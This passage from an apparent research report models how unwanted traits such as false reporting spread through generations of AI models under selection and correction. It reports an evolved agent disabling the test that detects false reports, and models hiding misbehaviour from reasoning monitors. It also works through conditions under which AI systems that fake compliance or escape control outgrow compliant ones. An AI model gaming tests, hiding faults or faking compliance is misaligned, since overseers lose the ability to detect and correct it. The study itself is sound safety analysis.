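The larger difference is that the first four experiments used fixed language models, so the instructions, tools and search methods around the models could evolve, but the models' own tendencies couldn't. In a line of trained models, the weights change in every generation, and many more traits can vary, including some that no test covers. Code is also copied exactly, whereas a new model may keep only about half of a parent's deviation. The experiments are therefore good evidence about agent code, for which companies can run the same kind of search, but much weaker evidence about how fast a trait would spread through models.

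A narrow score probably makes cheating look easier than it would be in a model release. In the test for false tool use, the score depended entirely on three tasks and one kind of marker. A single trick is less likely to fool a company that runs many different tests before releasing a model. But the company may test the agents that run its internal experiments much less thoroughly.

Faults in code are easier to find than faults in weights. Zhang and colleagues could point to the lines that had removed the markers, but they would have had no such lines to read if training had produced a model that evaded the same test.

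Two of these experiments checked every candidate for an unwanted trait. Zhang and colleagues scored all the agents in their 150-round run for false tool use, and Chen and colleagues' monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts. But neither study reports the trait's selection differential or heritability. The tool-use score also missed the agent that had disabled the test, and the alignment methods had no single line of descent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, which selected only for programming ability, would be good for estimating both quantities. Zhang and colleagues planned to publish its complete archive, which has about 40 parent-child pairs. Testing each agent for false reports would show whether the agents chosen as parents made more of them than the rest. It would also give the slope between parents and children, with a standard error of about 0.14 if the true slope is 0.5.

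## Estimates for four forms of AI development

No published experiment has measured a selection differential, a heritability and a correction rate in the same line of AI systems, so each quantity has to come from a different source, with guesses filling the gaps. The results show which inputs matter most, but they are not forecasts.

### The balance between selection and correction

Let D be the distance between an unwanted trait's average and the level developers intend, measured in standard deviations of the trait across candidates. In each generation, selection adds the response R, and developers then remove the fraction c of the total:

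new D = (1 − c)(D + R)

D stops changing when the correction removes exactly as much as selection added. Setting the new D equal to the old one gives the level at which it settles:

D = R(1 − c)/c

In the running example, R is 0.125. The following values are calculated from the two formulas:

| Correction rate, c | Deviation after ten generations | Level at which it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | Never settles |
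| 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.4 |
| 0.11 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Without correction, the deviation reaches one standard deviation after eight generations. If the rate of false reports has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, as assumed earlier, the excess stays at about 0.6 points when c = 0.5 and grows to about 12 points when c = 0.05.

A deviation of one standard deviation means that the average model in the line makes more false reports than 84% of the original candidates did. To keep the deviation below a level L indefinitely, developers need a correction rate of at least R/(R + L). In the running example, this minimum is 0.11 when L is one standard deviation.

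In each generation, D covers a fraction c of its remaining distance to the settling level. Learning in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* also closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. At c = 0.5, D covers 94% of the initial distance in four generations. At c = 0.05, it needs about 14 generations to cover half. The number of generations therefore matters a lot when correction is weak and very little when it is strong.

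Restarting every generation from the same base model also works like a correction, because each successor loses the fraction 1 − h² of what its parent had accumulated. The restarted line in the heritability calculation therefore levelled off at 0.25 standard deviations without any effort by the developers.

Harris describes a similar balance in biology, where mutation lowers average fitness, selection raises it, and the population settles in between. In the laboratory's case, selection causes the damage and design repairs it. But Harris argues against expecting self-designing AI systems to reach a steady state, because their redesigns don't lead back to earlier programs. The settling level is therefore a guide only while R and c stay roughly constant.

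### Why hidden traits have a low correction rate

Developers can remove only the part of a deviation that they detect, so if tests reveal 20% of it and retraining removes half of that part, c is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

A trait can also go uncorrected because it changes slowly. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules in each generation. Monitoring one generation at a time would miss the loss, but after 50 generations it adds up to 40%. If compliance starts at 95%, a developer comparing each model with its parent would, by this report's calculation, have to test both on about 4,600 tasks for the difference to equal two standard errors. Comparing a model with the one from ten generations earlier would take only about 80 tasks each. Keeping old models for comparison is therefore an easy way to raise c.

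Even a visible fault can last for several releases. OpenAI's *where the goblins came from* describes how GPT models used more and more metaphors about goblins and other creatures. OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded these metaphors while training a "Nerdy" personality, and no drop in benchmark scores revealed the problem. According to *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026), the first signs came after GPT-5.1, when mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The metaphors still appeared in early tests of GPT-5.5, four releases later.

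A training reward caused this habit, so it is an example of late correction rather than of selection. In the running example, four generations without correction would add half a standard deviation. OpenAI also added a line to GPT-5.5's standing instructions in Codex, its coding tool. Such an instruction can suppress a habit in one product, but it doesn't change the weights, so a successor that starts from them can still inherit the habit.

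Selection can lower c further by changing the makeup of the deviation. Suppose half of each generation's response is in behaviour that tests reveal and half is in behaviour they don't, and developers remove half of the visible deviation each generation. They remove 25% of the total deviation in the first generation but only about 8% in the tenth, because the hidden part builds up while the visible part stays small. By then the deviation is 0.69 standard deviations, whereas a constant c of 0.25 would have kept it below 0.375.

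Hidden faults may also increase faster than visible ones. In Harris's model, deceiving evaluators adds to a program's fitness, so selection favours faults that evaluators miss. Correcting models can also teach them to hide faults. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping.

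Two simulations support the general point, but only under their own assumptions. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), an imperfect alignment test determines which models reproduce. When the test had more influence on reproduction and mutation added new variants, the models' average true value fell from −0.058 to −0.083. Without mutation, the result depended largely on drift and the starting population.

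In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), people become worse at evaluating AI systems as the systems become more capable. The faster selection acts among AI variants, the sooner the average person ends up worse off than before AI. This happens later if people don't become worse at evaluating the systems.

### How long a variant takes to spread

The balance formula describes a trait that every candidate has to some degree. Other traits, such as a piece of code that disables a test, are either present or absent. In a large population with many parents, the time such a trait takes to spread depends on its growth advantage s, the difference between the logarithmic growth rates of carriers and non-carriers. For small advantages, s is nearly equal to the selection coefficient.

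Each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by e^s. At 1% of the population the ratio is 1 to 99, and at 99% it is 99 to 1, so it has to grow by a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, which gives:

time from 1% to 99% = 9.2/s generations

By this calculation, a variant with a 1% advantage takes about 920 generations to spread, one with a 10% advantage takes about 92, and one that doubles the growth rate takes 13. A variant that starts ten times rarer needs another 2.3/s generations.

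The formula doesn't work for a laboratory that keeps one parent, because a trait then goes from a few candidates to all of them in one step. Most of the time is spent waiting for a carrier to win. Suppose training newly produces the trait in one of every 100 candidates. If each carrier is 10% more likely to win than each non-carrier, the average wait is 91 rounds. The wait falls to 26 rounds if each carrier is four times as likely to win, and to six if it is 20 times as likely.

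### One laboratory's release line

The earlier estimates for post-trained models were 15, 33 or 113 generations in five years. The response to selection is calculated here by assuming that developers keep the best of 100 candidates and that heritability is 0.5. Nobody has published a correlation between benchmark scores and unwanted traits across candidate models, so the values used, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, are guesses. They give responses in the unwanted traits of about 0.04, 0.125 and 0.38 standard deviations per generation.

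The middle correction rate of 0.25 is based on results from Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which closed 23% and 29% of the gap in two searches for ways to reduce sycophancy. The low value of 0.05 is a guess for a trait that tests mostly miss.

The high value of 0.5 is also a guess, but there is some evidence that correction can reach beyond the faults developers target. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog reports that mixing a small amount of data demonstrating beneficial traits into a model's post-training made the model more truthful and more open to correction. The model also improved on dozens of separate evaluations of faults such as deception and reward hacking. This supports a high c for general misbehaviour, but it doesn't show that the improvement lasts through later generations.

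With the middle values, the line's deviation settles at 0.375 standard deviations, or about 2 percentage points of extra false reports. If c is 0.05 instead, the deviation reaches 1.9 standard deviations in five years and is still rising. A rare all-or-nothing trait that makes a candidate four times as likely to win would take an average of 26 rounds to enter the line, or about four years at 56 days per round.

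### Automated search over agent code

A team that rewrote an agent every day would complete 1,826 rounds in five years, but the line of descent would contain far fewer generations. AIDE² accepted seven of 99 rewrites, and the best programs found by open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve were typically four to six generations from their starting point after 100 rounds. At similar rates, the team would accumulate about 100 generations. The low estimate is six, for a team that starts again after each search, and the high estimate is 1,826, for a team that keeps every day's edit.

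If each accepted rewrite is the best of about 14, as in AIDE², the selection intensity is 1.70. Successors copy code exactly, so heritability is close to 1. With the same three guesses for the correlation, the response is 0.05, 0.17 or 0.51.

Correction is probably weaker than in a release line, because few teams read every edit that an automated search makes. In some experiments where nobody corrected the agents, they became less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that an agent's rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% as it learned from its own experience. One coding model refused 31.3% of risky coding requests before it trained on data it had generated, and 0.6% afterward. Its share of safe answers on general tests of harmful requests fell much less, from 70.5% to 63.5% on one test.

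*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measured how often attacks succeeded against agents that store and reuse their experiences. The success rate rose sharply at first and then levelled off, and no model returned to its initial safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept falling. The success rate probably levelled off because most of the early push towards unsafe behaviour had run out, since nothing in the set-up was meant to correct the agents. These changes took place within single agents, so they can't be used to estimate R, but they suggest that c is near zero without deliberate effort.

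The values used for c (0, 0.1 and 0.5) are all guesses. The middle case settles at 1.5 standard deviations, getting almost halfway there in the first six generations. The estimate would be very different with hidden grading of the kind AIDE² used. If hidden grading makes the correlation negative, R is also negative and selection helps the developers.

The balance formula also describes tricks poorly, because a single edit can produce one. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's 150-round run, one agent is known to have disabled the test that detects false reports. At a rate of one in 150 rewrites, a search with 99 rewrites has a 48% chance of producing at least one such trick. If reviewers catch 90% of tricks before scoring, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 6%.

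### The open-weight ecosystem

Few open-weight models become parents of many others. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of all fine-tuned models. Through what geneticists call hitchhiking, a quirk in one of those 52 can end up in thousands of derivatives even if it had nothing to do with the model's popularity.

If users had picked those 52 models by a single score, the selection intensity would be about 2.6. Their choices also depend on size, licence and timing, so this is an upper estimate. A generation here is a new set of base models, and the estimate assumes 5, 10 or 20 generations in five years. It also assumes a heritability of 0.5, because new base models can learn from the answers and recipes of popular older ones. The same guesses for the correlation give responses of 0.04, 0.13 and 0.39.

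The original developer has little power to correct copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people can use and modify open-weight models without the developer's oversight, and that many have fine-tuned models to disable safeguards. But users can repair their own copies, and developers can repair the next base model. The correction rates of 0, 0.05 and 0.2 are guesses that allow for both kinds of repair. With the middle values, the deviation is about one standard deviation after five years and still rising.

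Changes in the shares of model families give an estimate of spread times. *The ATOM Report* (2026) gives the share of derivative models that descend from each family. Meta's Llama fell from 25% in November 2023 to 11%, and Alibaba's Qwen reached 69% by February 2026. If Llama's 11% is also for February 2026, the natural logarithm of the ratio of its share to the combined share of all other families fell by about 0.44 a year. At that rate, a family would take about 21 years to go from 99% of derivatives to 1%.

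Qwen rose faster. The report puts its share at 40% or more from May 2025. If the share was exactly 40% then, the growth advantage was about 1.6 a year, and the share would take about six years to go from 1% to 99%. A higher starting share would mean a smaller advantage.

Model use changes much more quickly. *State of AI* (2026) analyses traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models handled more than half of the open-model traffic. By the end of the study, no model had more than 25%, and new ones often reached production-scale use within weeks. However, traffic measures the use of running copies rather than which models become parents of new ones.

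### Copying outside human control

In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems spread without anyone choosing them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026), by Lo and Zhao, gives the most detailed model of this. In the model, each copy either does something useful for people, which reduces its own replication, or puts all its resources into replicating. Occasionally, a failure hits every copy in a lineage. If people restore mainly the helpful copies, helping acts as insurance against these failures, and natural selection can sustain some of it.

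This insurance depends on people judging accurately and on AI systems needing them. With the inputs used earlier, failures in 2% of cycles and a 10% cost of helping, Lo and Zhao's formula gives these shares of helpful behaviour:

| Situation | Share of helpful behaviour that selection favours (calculated) |
|---|---|
| People always recognise helpful copies | 20% |
| People are right 95% of the time | 15% |
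| People are right less than about 86% of the time | 0 |
| People are always right, but the lineage can restore itself at least about a fifth as well as they can | 0 |

Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of inputs from ranges they considered illustrative. Selection favoured some helpful behaviour in 7.9% of the combinations, and enough of it for long-term human survival in 2.4%. These percentages are not probabilities of real outcomes. When they made all four main ranges more favourable at once, the 2.4% rose to 99.7%.

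Lo and Zhao simulated how quickly helpful behaviour would decline after human control ended. For 40 generations, control had favoured aligned types, meaning those that more often choose the helpful action. It imposed a 30% penalty on self-directed behaviour, which serves only the system's own replication, and gave a small reward for helpful behaviour. Over the first 50 generations after control ended, the share of helpful behaviour still averaged at least 87%. The share took a median of 600 to 2,200 generations, depending on the inputs, to come within 5 percentage points of the level that selection favoured.

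In another of their examples, alignment costs 5% of resources, failures are rare, and people support all AI systems equally. After 50 generations, the number of fully aligned systems relative to fully self-directed ones falls to about 7.7% of its initial value (0.95^50).

This looks much faster, but the two results are consistent. In the simulation, people are still more likely to restore helpful copies, so selection favours a mixture rather than complete selfishness. As the population approaches that mixture, the remaining types grow at almost the same rate, so the last part of the change is slow.

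The figure of 0.077 is also the factor by which the ratio of aligned to self-directed systems changes, not the aligned share of the population. After 50 generations, the aligned share falls to 7% if the two types start out equally common, but only to 98.7% if it starts at 99.9%. Forty generations with a 30% penalty would make self-directed types extremely rare, since 0.7^40 is less than one in a million. Starting from one in a million, a type with a 5% advantage would take about 270 generations to become as common as the other type.

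At Lo and Zhao's rate of one to four training cycles a year, 600 generations would take at least 150 years. If copies replaced one another weekly, 600 to 2,200 generations would take about 12 to 42 years.

Lo and Zhao also ask how strongly people should penalise bad behaviour while they still control copying. In their example, compliance costs 10% of growth, and evaluators misjudge 10% of systems. A system can also fake compliance at a cost of 15%, or escape control altogether at a cost of 20%. If π is the fraction of growth that a penalised system loses, the growth rates relative to an unpenalised self-directed system are:

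- Self-directed: 1 − 0.9π
- Compliant: 0.9(1 − 0.1π)
- Faking compliance: 0.85
- Escaped: 0.8

Real compliance grows fastest only if the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. At lower penalties, ignoring the rules does better. At higher penalties, faking compliance does better, because evaluators sometimes penalise compliant systems by mistake and a successful fake avoids that risk.

The range shrinks quickly as the evaluation error rate rises. By the same formulas, it is about 0.16 to 0.28 at an error rate of 20%, and above 27% no penalty favours real compliance. If faking is less of a burden than complying, no penalty does so at any error rate.

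But an excessive penalty could take a long time to do harm. At π = 0.9, fakers grow only about 4% faster than compliant systems, so they would need roughly 250 generations to go from 1% to 99% of the two groups' combined population. A release line has far fewer generations than that in five years, but fast self-copying could provide enough.

To compare this case with the others, we assume that one standard deviation more of self-directed behaviour avoids the cost of helping. With exact copying, the response in standard deviations then equals the growth advantage. Lo and Zhao's range for the cost is 2% to 50%, with a logarithmic midpoint of 10%. Costs of 2%, 10% and 50% give responses of 0.02, 0.105 and 0.69. We use 5, 20 or 260 generations in five years, where 260 means weekly copying, and we guess that people find and repair or delete 0, 1% or 10% of the deviation in each generation.

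### The four cases compared

These are the low, middle and high inputs for each case:

| Case | Generations in five years | Response, R | Correction rate, c | Generations for a variant to take over (weak, middle, strong advantage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release line | 15 / 33 / 113 | 0.04 / 0.125 / 0.38 | 0.05 / 0.25 / 0.5 | 91 / 26 / 6 |
| Agent code | 6 / 100 / 1,826 | 0.05 / 0.17 / 0.51 | 0 / 0.1 / 0.5 | 91 / 26 / 6 |
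| Open-weight ecosystem | 5 / 10 / 20 | 0.04 / 0.13 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.05 / 0.2 | 42 / 22 / 11 |
| Outside human control | 5 / 20 / 260 | 0.02 / 0.105 / 0.69 | 0 / 0.01 / 0.1 | 455 / 87 / 13 |

The last column is calculated. For release lines and agent code, it gives the average wait for a carrier to win, as in the single-parent example. For open-weight models, it uses the rates for Llama and Qwen with two generations a year, and the middle value is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale.

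The next table gives the calculated deviation after five years, in standard deviations. The ranges come from changing one input from its low to its high value while keeping the others at their middle values.

| Case | All inputs in the middle | Changing generations | Changing R | Changing c | Correction rate that keeps it below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release line | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 0.11 |
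| Agent code | 1.5 | 0.7 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 4.6 | 0.2 to 17 | 0.15 |
| Open-weight ecosystem | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.6 | 0.3 to 3.0 | 0.5 to 1.3 | 0.05 |
| Outside human control | 1.9 | 0.5 to 9.6 | 0.4 to 12 | 0.8 to 2.1 | 0.08 |

The largest estimates show only that the deviation is out of control. The estimate of 17 standard deviations assumes that, for 100 generations, training keeps supplying the same variation and nobody notices the result.

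For release lines and agent code, the correction rate changes the result most. The number of generations has no visible effect on the release line, because at c = 0.25 the deviation has nearly settled after ten rounds. The release line deviates by more than one standard deviation only if c is below about 0.11 or the correlation between the trait and the score is above about 0.27. Both could be true of a trait that helps a model look successful and is hard to detect. With a correlation of 0.3 and c = 0.05, the deviation would be nearly 6 standard deviations after five years.

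For open-weight models, the response matters most, mainly because correction has only about ten generations to act. For AI outside human control, the selective disadvantage of helpful behaviour and the speed of copying matter most, because the assumed correction is weak throughout its range.

These rankings partly reflect how wide the guessed ranges are. Changing each input by the same factor gives a fairer comparison. In the release line, doubling R doubles the deviation, and halving c from 0.25 to 0.125 multiplies it by about 2.3. Doubling the number of generations leaves it almost unchanged.

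With the middle responses, correcting 5% to 15% of the deviation per generation would keep it below one standard deviation for five years in each of the four cases. A laboratory can plausibly make that correction for a fault it knows how to measure. Nobody can correct every copy of a model with open weights, and copies outside human control would have to be found before they could be corrected.
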